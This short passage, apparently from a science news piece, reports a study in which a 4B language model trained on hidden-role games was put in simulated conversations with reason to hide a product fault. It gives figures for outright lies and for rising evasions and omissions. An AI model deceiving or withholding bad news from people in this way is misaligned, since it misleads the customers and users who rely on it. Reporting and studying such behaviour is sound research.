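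Training a model to win can also reward behaviour that people wouldn't want in a partner. He and colleagues put their 4B model into simulated conversations where it had a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product. After 240 training updates on hidden-role games, the model lied outright in 31% of the conversations, down from 47% after imitation alone. Partial lies, such as evasions and omissions, rose from 27% to 45%, and the share of truthful conversations didn't change significantly. Another language model played the customer, and no people took part in the games.
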